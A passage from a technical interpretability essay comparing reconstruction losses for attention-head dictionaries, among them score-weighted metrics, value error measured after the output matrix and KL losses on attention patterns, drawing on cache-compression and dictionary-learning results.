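which is the same as before. (Any biases transform along with their matrices.) The head attends exactly as it did, but its squared query error has changed from $\lVert W_Q e \rVert^2$ to $\lVert A W_Q e \rVert^2$.

In the simplest case, we halve $W_Q$ and double $W_K$. Every query becomes half as long and every key twice as long, so the scores stay the same. But the squared query error falls to a quarter of its original value, and the squared key error quadruples. If both errors start at 4, their sum rises from 8 to 17, and an autoencoder trained with the rescaled weights would use more of its features to represent the keys.

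The variance scaling described earlier fixes this case but not the general one. Suppose the queries have two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the reconstruction loses the first one completely, and with it 50% of the query variance. Multiplying the first row of $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing the first row of $W_K$ by 10 leaves the scores unchanged, but the same reconstruction now loses 100/101 of the query variance, or about 99%.

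Rotary encoding removes most of this freedom, because $A$ must now commute with the rotation for every distance between query and key. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that $A$ can still turn each rotating pair of coordinates by some angle and scale it by some factor. A head with 64 dimensions has 32 pairs, so $A$ has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Scaling a pair changes squared lengths, while turning it preserves them. Halving $W_Q$ and doubling $W_K$ is an allowed scaling, so it still leaves the attention scores unchanged. The tenfold change does too, if it applies to both coordinates of a pair.

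*FPTQuant* (2025) uses this freedom to prepare rotary models for storage at lower precision, merging scalings and rotations of this kind into their query and key weights. Before any rounding, the modified model computes the same function as the original, but training with the separate-term loss could produce a different dictionary.

The geometry of a trained model's particular $W_Q$ and $W_K$ is a fact about that model, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, so one could argue that the loss only has to work for those matrices. But a result that depends on their geometry describes one set of parameters and not the function they compute, so researchers would have to check that it holds across training runs. Yao and colleagues also prove that, without rotary encoding, no fixed inner product on query or key space stays unchanged under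 all the replacements, so the metric has to come from the queries and keys themselves.

### Weighting by the keys and queries that occur

A query error matters to the scores only if some key points along it. To build this into the loss, suppose that the reconstruction changes only the query, by $\delta_q = W_Q e$. The score against a key $k$ then changes by $\delta_q \cdot k / \sqrt{64}$. Squaring this and averaging over keys gives

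$$\frac{1}{64}\, \mathbb{E}_k\big[(\delta_q \cdot k)^2\big] = \frac{1}{64}\, \delta_q^\top C_K\, \delta_q = \frac{1}{64}\, e^\top W_Q^\top C_K W_Q\, e, \qquad C_K = \mathbb{E}[k k^\top]$$

$C_K$ is the second-moment matrix of the keys. It gives a high weight to directions in which keys are long, and no weight to directions that no key has. The same steps for a key error $\delta_k = W_K e$ give

$$\frac{1}{64}\, e^\top W_K^\top C_Q W_K\, e, \qquad C_Q = \mathbb{E}[q q^\top]$$

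Both expressions are expected squared score errors. Refactoring the matrices does not change them, because the second moments change in the opposite way to the errors. The replacement turns $k$ into $A^{-\top} k$, so $C_K$ becomes $A^{-\top} C_K A^{-1}$, and

$$(A \delta_q)^\top \big(A^{-\top} C_K A^{-1}\big) (A \delta_q) = \delta_q^\top C_K\, \delta_q$$

Yao and colleagues derive the version of this formula for keys to tell when two keys are interchangeable. They propose it as a replacement for the cosine similarity in KeyDiff, a method that deletes stored keys to save memory, but they do not test it. The formula becomes a reconstruction loss if the two keys are the original and the rebuilt one.

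A small example shows how much squared key error and score error can differ. Let the query second moments be $C_Q = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0.01)$, so queries are large in the first coordinate and small in the second. The score errors below omit the division by the head dimension.

| Key error | Squared length | Expected squared score error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 4 × 0.5² = 1 |

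The first error has four times the squared length of the second but a hundredth of its effect on attention scores.

Refactoring can also make the second column agree with the third. Multiplying the first query coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 10 brings both second moments to 1. The keys change by the inverse factors, 2 and 0.1, so the two key errors become (0, 0.1) and (1, 0), with squared lengths of 0.01 and 1. For a head without rotary encoding, some factorisation always makes plain key error equal to score error. But a single factorisation does this for both queries and keys only if $C_Q C_K$ is a multiple of the identity, which there is no reason to expect of a trained head.

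Computing $C_Q$ and $C_K$ takes one pass over a sample of activations, and each is only a $64 \times 64$ matrix. When several query heads share one set of keys, as in many newer models, $C_Q$ is the sum over those heads. If the model uses query-key normalisation, both the errors and the second moments must be computed from the normalised vectors.

Rotary encoding requires one more average. A query at position $i$ meets the key from position $j$ after a relative rotation $P_{j-i}$, so

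$$C_K = \mathbb{E}\big[P_{j-i}\, k_j k_j^\top P_{j-i}^\top\big]$$

over the distances that occur in the data. Some pairs of coordinates turn many times over a typical distance. For those, the average has almost no preferred direction within the pair, and the weight depends only on how long the keys are there.

Franco and Crovella found that the directions that matter to a score change with the input, so an average over many texts can be wrong for a particular one. A direction that matters in one text out of a thousand gets a low weight in $C_K$, even if errors along it would ruin the scores in that text.

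### When the query and the key are both wrong

The derivation changed one side of the dot product at a time. An autoencoder that replaces the whole residual stream changes both, and the score error is then

$$s - \hat{s} = \frac{\delta_q \cdot k + q \cdot \delta_k - \delta_q \cdot \delta_k}{\sqrt{64}}$$

If the errors at the two positions are unrelated to the vectors they come from, the first two terms do not reinforce each other on average. But an L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which makes the errors point along the original vectors, so the terms do reinforce each other. Suppose every query and key comes out 10% too short. The rebuilt score is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of the original, so the squared score error is $0.19^2$, or about 3.6% of the squared score. Squaring the first two terms separately and adding them gives only 2%.

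Computing the score errors directly avoids this problem. For each text in a batch, this means averaging the squared differences between the original and rebuilt scores over all pairs of positions. This method also handles rotation and rare directions without an averaged matrix. For one head and a text of 1,024 tokens, computing each set of scores takes about 33,000 multiplications per token, far fewer than the encoder requires.

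Memory is more of a constraint, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. For this reason, *EchoKV* (2026), a method for shrinking stored keys and values, uses squared error on the attention output instead of comparing attention weights. The second-moment form avoids this growth and works on shuffled tokens from many texts, the usual training data for sparse autoencoders.

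### Measuring value errors after the output matrix

The plain value term $\lVert W_V e \rVert^2$ has the same defect as the query and key terms. Replacing $W_V$ by $A W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O A^{-1}$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, leaves the head's output unchanged but can change this term, so its size is arbitrary. Rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys, so $A$ can still be any invertible matrix in rotary models, as Tran and colleagues show.

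The repair is to measure the error after the output matrix, in the residual stream, where the head's contribution ends up:

$$\lVert W_O W_V e \rVert^2 = e^\top W_V^\top W_O^\top W_O W_V\, e$$

A reconstruction error's effect on a head's output through its values depends only on the product $W_O W_V$. *Attention-Weighted Value Projection for KV-Cache Compression* (Salfati, 2026) gives an example of how measuring error before $W_O$ can mislead. Suppose the two coordinates of a head's averaged values have sizes 10 and 1, and $W_O$ multiplies the first by 0.001 and the second by 1. Losing the first coordinate causes a squared error of 100 before $W_O$ but only 0.0001 after it. Losing the second causes a squared error of 1 both before and after $W_O$.

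The formula still treats each token on its own, whereas a head outputs an average over tokens. A second example from Salfati has two tokens with values (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and a head that gives each of them half its attention. The average is (0, 1). The first coordinate holds 90% of the values' squared length and contributes nothing, because the 3 and the −3 cancel. To account for this, the loss has to average the errors before measuring them:

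$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}} = \sum_i \Big\lVert W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, e_j \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the original attention pattern, which the loss holds fixed. This version needs whole texts in each batch. If errors at different tokens are roughly uncorrelated, a version that takes less compute multiplies the squared error of token $j$ by $\sum_i A_{ij}^2$. A token then adds almost nothing to the loss if no later position attends to it, and a great deal if it receives most of the head's attention.

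Putting the per-token terms together gives a new metric matrix for a single head:

$$M = \frac{\alpha_S}{64}\big(W_Q^\top C_K W_Q + W_K^\top C_Q W_K\big) + \alpha_O\, W_V^\top W_O^\top W_O W_V$$

The query and key terms are now both in units of squared score, so they no longer need separate weights. The remaining choice is how much output error to trade for a unit of score error. The rank of $M$ is still at most 192, so the ridge term is just as necessary as before. The training code changes very little. With $C_K = L_K L_K^\top$, the query rows of $R$ become $L_K^\top W_Q$ up to a constant, and the key and value rows change in the same way.

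### What cache compression has tested

The closest experiments come from work on reducing the memory that language models use. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This key-value cache can take up more memory than the model itself when the text is long. Low-rank projection can shrink the cache by storing, say, 64 numbers per key instead of 128 and rebuilding the rest from them. Choosing which directions to keep requires a measure of error.

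The standard choice is to keep the directions that minimise squared error on the keys, using a singular value decomposition (SVD). Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025), in *KQ-SVD*, minimise squared score error instead. With keys as the rows of $K$ and queries as the rows of $Q$, they look for two matrices $A$ and $B$ with $R$ columns each that minimise

$$\lVert K A B^\top Q^\top - K Q^\top \rVert_F^2$$

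and the cache then stores $KA$, with $R$ numbers per token. The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. If $\delta_k$ is the error in one rebuilt key, the objective is the sum of $\delta_k^\top Q^\top Q\, \delta_k$ over all keys. Since $Q^\top Q$ is $C_Q$ times the number of queries, this is the score-weighted loss for key errors derived above.

The problem has an exact solution. The approximated score matrix has rank $R$ at most, and no matrix of that rank can come closer to $KQ^\top$ than its truncated SVD. Lesens and colleagues show that one can reach this limit with $A = K^{+}\hat{U}$ and $B = K^\top \hat{U}$, where $K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$ and $\hat{U}$ holds the top $R$ left singular vectors of $KQ^\top$. They also calculate how much worse the key-only method does:

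$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{key-only}} - \mathrm{err}_{\text{best}} = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \sigma_i(KQ^\top)^2 - \lVert K \hat{V}_K \hat{V}_K^\top Q^\top \rVert_F^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ are singular values and $\hat{V}_K$ holds the directions that the key-only method keeps. The gap is zero only if the top $R$ left singular vectors of $K$ and of $KQ^\top$ span the same space.

To motivate the method, Lesens and colleagues bound the error in the attention layer's output. With one row per token, and $W_O$ multiplying from the right, the bound is

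$$\lVert \tilde{Y} - Y \rVert_2 \le \sum_{h} \left( \frac{\lVert V_h W_{O,h} \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}\, \lVert Q_h K_h^\top - Q_h \tilde{K}_h^\top \rVert_2 + \lVert (V_h - \tilde{V}_h) W_{O,h} \rVert_2 \right)$$

The first term for each head $h$ is its score error multiplied by the size of its values after the output matrix is applied. The second is its value error after the output matrix is applied. As a rough guide, the first term suggests giving score errors more weight in heads that write large vectors.

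The value half of the bound can fail, however, because the proof assumes that the spectral norm of an attention matrix is at most 1. If all $T$ positions attend to the first token, the norm is $\sqrt{T}$. An error in that token's value then appears in every row of the output, and for 2,048 tokens the total error is about 45 times what the bound allows. Heads that put most of their attention on the first token are common, which is a practical reason to weight value errors by attention. The score half holds if one measures the score error with the Frobenius norm, which the method minimises. The exact solution and the experiments do not depend on the bound.

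The experiments used the open models Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Lesens and colleagues fitted the projections on 128 passages of web text with 2,048 tokens each, and measured errors on 32 others. In each layer, all methods kept the same number of directions, enough to retain 90% of the squared length of the keys. A third method, EigenAttention, stacks keys and queries in one matrix and minimises their combined squared error.

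The key-only method necessarily rebuilt the keys best, but it had larger errors in the scores and the attention output. The problem was worse in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, where several query heads share each set of keys. KQ-SVD and EigenAttention were about equally accurate on keys, queries and values taken separately, but KQ-SVD was more accurate on the scores and had the lowest output error in all four models. Lesens and colleagues plot these errors without tabulating them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. They also took the keys and queries from the uncompressed model and did not measure how compression affected its predictions.

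They also showed the factorisation problem in a real model by multiplying Llama2-7B's keys by a constant and dividing its queries by the same constant, which leaves attention unchanged. The errors of KQ-SVD and the key-only method stayed the same. EigenAttention's error rose with the constant, and at a factor of 10 it nearly matched the key-only method's error because the keys dominated the stacked matrix. Without rescaling, the separate query and key terms of a projection-weighted loss have the same weakness. The test covers only a single overall factor, and the key-only method would fail under a less uniform change.

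Benfenati, Risso and colleagues (2026), in *Don't be so Stief!*, choose the projections by gradient descent on the error in the output of the whole layer, after the residual connection, the normalisation and the multilayer perceptron. On Llama3-8B, with half of the dimensions kept, EigenAttention had a 29.6% lower error in the attention output, but their method had a 5.2% lower error in the layer's output. At equal memory, their method lowered perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) on web text by up to 4.2 and raised accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, by up to 8.9 percentage points. With very mild compression, the two methods were about equal, and EigenAttention was sometimes better.

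This result is a reason not to treat attention-output error as a measure of damage to the model. It matters less when the aim is to explain one head, because the goal is then to preserve that head's own scores and output. Benfenati and colleagues did not run KQ-SVD, so their comparison does not show whether optimising the layer's output works better than optimising the scores.

*BELT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It measures value errors after both the attention average and $W_O$, and key errors by their effect on the attention weights after softmax. With 70% of Qwen3-32B's cache removed, BELT scored 23.3 points higher than the best alternative tested on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. But BELT also learns how many directions to give each head, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to the loss. The comparison also omitted A3, an earlier method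 that targets score errors, because it does not work with Qwen3's query-key normalisation. On two LLaMA models where A3 could run, BELT had the best perplexity and accuracy.

### From shared subspaces to sparse dictionaries

These experiments make it quite likely that a score-weighted loss would also lower score errors in a sparse autoencoder, but by how much is harder to say. A low-rank projection discards the same directions on every token, so if it is fitted with a poor metric, it always loses some that matter to the scores. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have thousands of directions and use a different few for each token. Even when trained on plain squared error, it may learn a feature for a rare direction that matters a great deal to the scores, which would leave less error for the weighting to remove.

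The cache results also don't show whether lower score error comes with dictionary features that are easier or harder to interpret. A low-rank method finds a subspace, and any set of axes for that subspace gives the same error, but researchers want to interpret the individual directions in a dictionary.

KQ-SVD and sparse autoencoders also differ in training, because KQ-SVD can calculate its optimum, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to find a good dictionary by gradient descent. Liu and colleagues give some idea of how much this can matter. They fine-tuned projections in LLaMA-3.1-8B from two starting points, their calculated solution and a random one. At 50% compression, average accuracy on six tasks was 68.3% from the calculated start and 59.5% from the random one, even though both runs used the same objective and data.

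Cache compression also works on keys and values the model has already computed and leaves the current token's query exact, whereas an error in a reconstructed residual stream reaches the queries, keys and values of every head in the layer.

Both approaches depend on the sample of text. *OjaKV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a low-rank projection on Wikipedia articles. The projection lost 3.5% of the squared length on those articles and 25.5% on news articles. Updating it on the start of the new text reduced the latter figure to 9.7%. The matrices $C_Q$ and $C_K$ also come from a sample, so they are worth computing on several kinds of text before settling on the loss.

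Some cache compression methods use sparse dictionaries. *Lexico* (2024) rebuilds each key or value from a few learned directions, on the hypothesis that keys lie in a mixture of low-dimensional subspaces rather than a single one. *FAD-KV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with 4,096 directions, using 8 for each vector, and replaces unused directions as the text goes on. Both methods train their dictionaries on plain squared error. A score-weighted version for keys would need little new code. It would multiply the keys by the square root of $C_Q$, train the dictionary as usual, and multiply the learned directions by the inverse of that square root. Comparing the two versions at equal sparsity would test the metric directly on a dictionary, without one error affecting queries, keys and values together.

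## Training on the attention pattern itself

Many errors in a head's scores barely change the attention pattern that softmax makes from them. For a single query, the weights in the pattern are

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels, so the pattern stays the same.

Some query and key errors shift all of a query's scores equally, which leaves its attention pattern unchanged. If all the keys in a text share a large component, a query error does this when its dot product with each key comes only from that component. An identical error in every key has the same effect, which is why the key bias in GPT-2 small doesn't change where its heads attend. A score-weighted loss still penalizes both kinds of error. Rotary encoding removes much of this tolerance for key errors, because it rotates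 a shared key error by a different angle at each position.

### The cost of a score error

A loss on the pattern needs a measure of distance between two sets of weights. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and comes in units called nats when one uses natural logarithms. Let $\hat{A}$ be the pattern after reconstruction and $\varepsilon_j = \hat{s}_j - s_j$ the error in each score. The ratio of the two softmax denominators is $\sum_j A_j e^{\varepsilon_j}$, so

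$$\mathrm{KL}(A \,\Vert\, \hat{A}) = \sum_j A_j \ln \frac{A_j}{\hat{A}_j} = \ln \sum_j A_j e^{\varepsilon_j} - \sum_j A_j \varepsilon_j$$

This is exact. For small errors, one can replace $e^{\varepsilon}$ with $1 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2/2$ and $\ln(1+u)$ with $u - u^2/2$. The linear terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(A \,\Vert\, \hat{A}) \approx \frac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_j A_j \varepsilon_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j A_j \varepsilon_j\Big)^2\Big]$$

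The bracket is the variance of the score errors, with each position weighted by its attention. An error that is the same at every position has no variance, so it adds nothing to the loss. An error at a position with little attention has little weight.

Take three positions with scores 4, 0 and −4. Softmax gives them 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% of the attention.

| Score error | Squared score error | Exact KL (nats) |
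|---|---|---|
| +1 on the first | 1 | 0.007 |
| +1 on the second | 1 | 0.012 |
| +1 on the third | 1 | 0.0002 |
| +1 on all three | 3 | 0 |

Squared score error treats the second and third rows alike, although one costs about 50 times as much as the other.

Positions that each receive negligible attention can still matter together. If 500 positions hold 0.1% of the attention each, an error of +1 on one of them adds 0.0007 nats to the loss, but the same error on all 500 adds 0.12 nats.

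The variance formula also fails for large errors. Suppose the reconstruction raises the third score from −4 to 4, so the head splits its attention almost evenly between the first and third positions. The formula gives a KL of 0.011 nats, but the true KL is 0.68. Lowering the score by the same amount gives a true KL of only 0.002. The formula weights each position by its original attention, so it largely misses attention that moves to a position that had almost none. A training loss should therefore use the exact KL where possible.

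### A metric that changes with every query

The variance formula is still useful for comparing a pattern loss with the fixed matrices described earlier. If only the query is wrong, by $\delta_q = W_Q e$, each score changes by $\delta_q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}$, up to sign. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{128}\, e^\top W_Q^\top\, \Gamma\, W_Q\, e, \qquad \Gamma = \sum_j A_j (k_j - \bar{k})(k_j - \bar{k})^\top, \qquad \bar{k} = \sum_j A_j k_j$$

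This is the score-weighted metric with $\Gamma$ in place of the key second-moment matrix $C_K$. $\Gamma$ weights each key by the attention it receives and depends only on how the keys differ from the average key. It also varies with the query, so no single metric matrix describes the loss.

If a head splits its attention evenly between two keys, then $\Gamma = \tfrac{1}{4}(k_1 - k_2)(k_1 - k_2)^\top$, and only the component of a small query error along $k_1 - k_2$ matters. If the head puts almost all its attention on one key, $\Gamma$ is close to zero and a small query error has little effect in any direction.

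For an error $\delta_k$ in the key at position $j$ alone, the cost to the query at position $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{128}\, A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})\, (q_i \cdot \delta_k)^2$$

The factor $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$ is largest when the position holds half of the attention, and it approaches zero at both extremes.

A pattern loss accounts for competition between positions, which is hard to see in a single score. Kamath and colleagues can split any score into contributions from pairs of features, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. A head could do this by giving the first kind higher scores, but studying one query and one key at a time would not reveal the behavior.

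*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* tries to capture the competition from the weights alone. It computes a score for every pair of dictionary features and applies softmax across the key features to get the share of attention each would receive. This makes every feature in the dictionary compete at once, whereas in a real text a key competes only with the other positions the query can attend to.

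### Bilinear dictionary learning

In 2024, researchers trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small's attention patterns with a method called bilinear sparse dictionary learning. An attention score is bilinear because it is linear in the query when the key is fixed, and vice versa. The researchers decided against training separate autoencoders on queries and keys because these would not show which query features interact with which key features. Separate autoencoders would also use features to reproduce variation in low scores, which softmax turns into weights close to zero.

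The method trains two transcoders side by side. Both read the normalised residual stream at the start of a layer. One produces the queries of all 12 heads and the other produces their keys:

$$\hat{q} = D_Q z^Q + b_Q, \qquad \hat{k} = D_K z^K + b_K$$

Here $z^Q$ and $z^K$ are sparse activations, and the columns of $D_Q$ and $D_K$ are the learned directions. The researchers never penalised the distance between $\hat{q}$ and $q$ or between $\hat{k}$ and $k$. If $D$ stands for the KL divergence between two patterns, and $A(q, k)$ for the pattern that a set of queries and keys produces, the loss was, up to the weights on its terms,

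$$D\big(A(q,k),\, A(\hat{q},\hat{k})\big) + D\big(A(q,k),\, A(\hat{q},k)\big) + D\big(A(q,k),\, A(q,\hat{k})\big) + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The sparsity penalty was $L_{0.5}$, which grows with the square root of each activation and so shrinks large activations less than an L1 penalty does.

The first term alone leaves the learned queries and keys undetermined, because different queries and keys can produce the same scores. The two auxiliary terms prevent this by pairing the rebuilt queries with the original keys and the rebuilt keys with the original queries. They also make training easier, because with the original keys, the scores are linear in the rebuilt queries and the KL divergence is convex in them. The researchers later said that the auxiliary terms did not seem very important, since training still converged without them, but more slowly and to a slightly higher error. They had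 no like-for-like comparison, because they had settled on these terms early and changed other things afterwards.

A second stage looks for the pairs of features that matter. Multiplying the two decoders gives a table $F_h$ for each head $h$, whose entry $(a, b)$ is the contribution to the score when query feature $a$ and key feature $b$ are both active with strength 1. The largest entries are not necessarily the important ones, because a feature may be much weaker or stronger than 1 in practice, and two features may never occur in the same text, or never in the right order. The model might even place the directions of such a pair close together because the two features cannot interfere.

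The researchers therefore trained a mask $m_h$, with one value for each entry, and computed the scores as

$$\hat{s}^{\,h}_{ij} = (z^Q_i)^\top (F_h \odot m_h)\, z^K_j$$

leaving aside biases and scaling. The mask started at 1 everywhere. Training combined the KL divergence from the true pattern with an $L_{0.5}$ penalty on the mask, which pushed entries to zero if the pattern did not need them.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* uses a procedure that takes less compute. It takes the 16 query-side and 16 key-side units with the largest weights in each head, ranks their 256 pairs by interaction strength, and replays the top five on prompts. The replay can remove pairs that never occur together, but it cannot recover a pair that has a small coefficient and large activations, which a trained mask could keep.

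### What the dictionaries contained

The experiments covered layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. Each transcoder had 2,400 features, and between 14 and 20 were active on a token. The 12 tables together had about 69 million entries, and the mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. This percentage is inflated because most features had died, meaning they no longer activated on any text, and masking a dead feature has no effect. The researchers put the share removed among live features at 80 to 90%.

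| Features still live | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query dictionary | 144 | 157 | 270 |
| Key dictionary | 524 | 256 | 466 |

Roughly 80 to 95% of the features died in each dictionary. One possible reason is that attention in a layer depends on far fewer features than the residual stream carries. Another is poor training, since the researchers did not use resampling, a common technique for reviving dead features. The number of live features changed little when they varied the dictionary size and the learning rate, which favors the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

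The surviving features were active on an unusually large share of tokens, partly because so few survived. With 14 to 20 of layer 2's 144 query features active per token, the average feature is active on 10 to 14% of tokens. If the same number were active in a dictionary with 16,000 live features, the average would be close to 0.1%.

These dictionaries are also smaller than the spaces they describe. The queries of one layer have 768 dimensions in total, and the layer 2 transcoder has only 144 features, which can span at most 144 dimensions, so it cannot reproduce the queries in full. The researchers did not report an obvious baseline, a low-rank projection fitted to the scores like the ones used for cache compression. Without it, it is hard to tell how much of the result depends on sparse features and how much on the small number of dimensions that attention needs.

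The rebuilt patterns looked accurate, with small discrepancies where attention was more spread out. When the researchers replaced the true patterns with the rebuilt ones, the model recovered almost all the performance it lost when they set the patterns to zero. But zeroing one layer's pattern does relatively little damage, so this test is easy to pass.

A harder test used the sentences about Mary and John. In layer 10, head 0 is a name mover, and head 7 suppresses the copying of names. For both heads, the strongest pair joined a key feature active on names with a query feature active where a name would naturally come next. A different query feature, active on titles that usually come before names, attended to the same name feature. The researchers suggested that "name moving" may be several tasks with different triggers, which could explain why the model has so many heads that appear to do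 the same thing.

This pair explains why the heads attend to names, but not why they attend to Mary rather than John. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found a similar result by splitting the model's weights into components. At the token "to", attention to "Mary" depended most on a general key component for names and on query components for prepositions and for contexts around a name. Removing these query-key pairs moved attention away from "Mary", but the decomposition contained no component specific to that name.

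One of the densest query features at first seemed impossible to interpret. The mask showed that in several heads it interacted strongly with a key feature that is active only on the marker at the start of each text. Heads often attend to this marker when they have nothing useful to copy, so the query feature may work as an off switch, which would explain why it is active so often. Other random samples included a query feature for months paired with a key feature for numbers. Many of the features and pairs remained opaque.

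The evidence that the pattern loss itself helped is an informal comparison. When the researchers trained dictionaries on squared error in the queries and keys instead, they needed about 16,000 features to get similarly accurate patterns, compared with 2,400 with the pattern loss. They cautioned that they had spent little time on these runs and had probably not tuned them well, and they did not say how many of the 16,000 features were live. The difference is large enough to suggest that much of the variation in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention, but better training could change the ratio a lot.

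### QK diagonalization

The masked tables still leave many interactions to interpret. With 20 active features on each side, a single score has up to 400 terms, and Friedman and colleagues note that the outcome can depend on the balance between positive and negative ones. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described preliminary work at Anthropic on a simpler form, which they call QK diagonalization. Each query feature interacts with exactly one key feature:

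$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_f a_f(q_i)\, b_f(k_j)$$

Separate encoders compute the activations $a_f$ and $b_f$ from the original head's query and key. Summing the products $a_f b_f$ over $f$ and applying softmax gives the rebuilt pattern, and training minimises the mean squared error between this and the original pattern. Sparsity penalties apply to $a_f$, $b_f$ and their products.

To be useful, such a decomposition must have far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. The singular value decomposition that Franco and Crovella used already splits a head with 64 dimensions exactly into 64 products. Jermyn and colleagues found it hard to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 at an L0 well below the head dimension. Even an error of 0.25 would leave a quarter of the pattern's variation unexplained.

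In almost every variant, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Induction means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of something similar to it. Some of these features were specific, such as one for surnames and one for syllables beginning with C or K. When the dictionary covered a single head, the other features were dead or almost never active. When it covered a whole layer, they often remained active but cancelled out, with half raising the attention scores and half lowering them. Adding features normally reduces an autoencoder's error at a given L0, but it did not do so here.

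The choice of loss may have made training harder. Suppose a head should attend to the first of two positions, but the reconstruction puts 99.9% of the attention on the second. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a rebuilt score is $\hat{A}_j - A_j$, so the first score gets a gradient of about −1. With the summed squared error of the pattern, the gradient passes through softmax and shrinks to about −0.004. Training therefore corrects confidently wrong reconstructions slowly. Jermyn and colleagues suspected the architecture instead, and turned to features in which each side is a vector with several dimensions rather than a single number.

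There are good reasons to doubt that query and key features pair one-to-one. In bilinear dictionary learning, one key feature for names paired with several query features, whereas a diagonal dictionary would need a separate copy of it for each query feature. Luger and colleagues also doubt that a sum of one-dimensional heads can approximate every real head well.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found features of both kinds in Llama 3.1-8B. Their method needs no training, but someone has to name the feature in advance. It averages the products of queries with matching keys $k^+$, and subtracts the same average for keys $k^-$ that do not match:

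$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\, (k^+)^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\, (k^-)^\top]$$

The number of large singular values gives the feature's dimension. The trace of $\Delta C$ is the average gap between the unscaled scores of matching and non-matching keys, and softmax depends on such gaps. In heads that pick out items of a requested category, each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up one dimension. In heads that find which box contains an object, the order in which the boxes appeared usually took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity nine or ten.

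To test these subspaces, Lee and colleagues swapped the corresponding parts of two keys. Swapping the order and identity parts together moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Swapping the category part also moved attention, but not all of it, so those heads also use something else. If features with nine or ten dimensions are common, a dictionary with only one dimension per feature will split them into many pieces, whatever loss it is trained with.

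### Newer attempts with other targets

Several recent methods explain attention patterns without training on them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into rank-one components. It trains them so that only a few are needed on any token, and so that removing the rest, even in combinations chosen to do damage, changes the model's predictions as little as possible. The loss is a KL divergence between the model's output probabilities, not between attention patterns. Each attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of one query component and one key component.

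This approach finds interactions that span several heads. One pair of components in the second layer makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's query component sharply reduced that attention in all of those heads. The two components are needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Most attention scores in the layer seem to involve at least one component that is almost always in use, so the dense features in GPT-2 small seem less likely to be a training failure.

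Another query component responds strongly to most forms of "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when an earlier word such as "it" or "there" supplies a matching key. Squared error on the query would penalize every omission of the component, even when no key matches it.

The decomposition is approximate. Keeping only the components it marks as needed raised the model's cross-entropy loss from 2.71 to 2.94. A change in one head's pattern can also fail to affect an output loss if later layers compensate for it, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain that head.

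A more ambitious approach is to replace the whole attention layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide layer with many simple heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Some heads were interpretable, but the results were messy, which Jermyn and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of scaling to many heads and the lack of a clear measure for choosing among many possible designs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) had more success with a replacement called Lorsa, which, together with transcoders, recovered an induction circuit in a two-layer model. Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns instead of learning new ones, so they cannot explain how those patterns form.

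Another option is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights become exactly zero. The retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the measured influence on an output. Having fewer pairs would reduce the compute needed for a pattern loss, but the features would describe the retrained model rather than the original.

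### When to train on the pattern

A pattern loss is most attractive for explaining why a head attends sharply to some positions over others. Most of the variation in such a head's scores has no effect on its attention, and a fixed matrix cannot isolate the part that does, because that part depends on the other keys in the text.

The same dependence on context can leave gaps in the dictionary. Suppose a name has a score of 10 and the only other position has a score of 0. A reconstruction that halves both scores adds only 0.006 nats to the loss. If the text also contains a second name with a score of 7, halving all three scores adds 0.09 nats. Training mostly on texts with one name therefore puts little pressure on the dictionary to learn what separates two names, and it may fail when both appear. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples for their answer-selection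 head, so ordinary training text may rarely involve the choice that someone wants to explain. A score-weighted loss would keep more of the information that a given text doesn't use.

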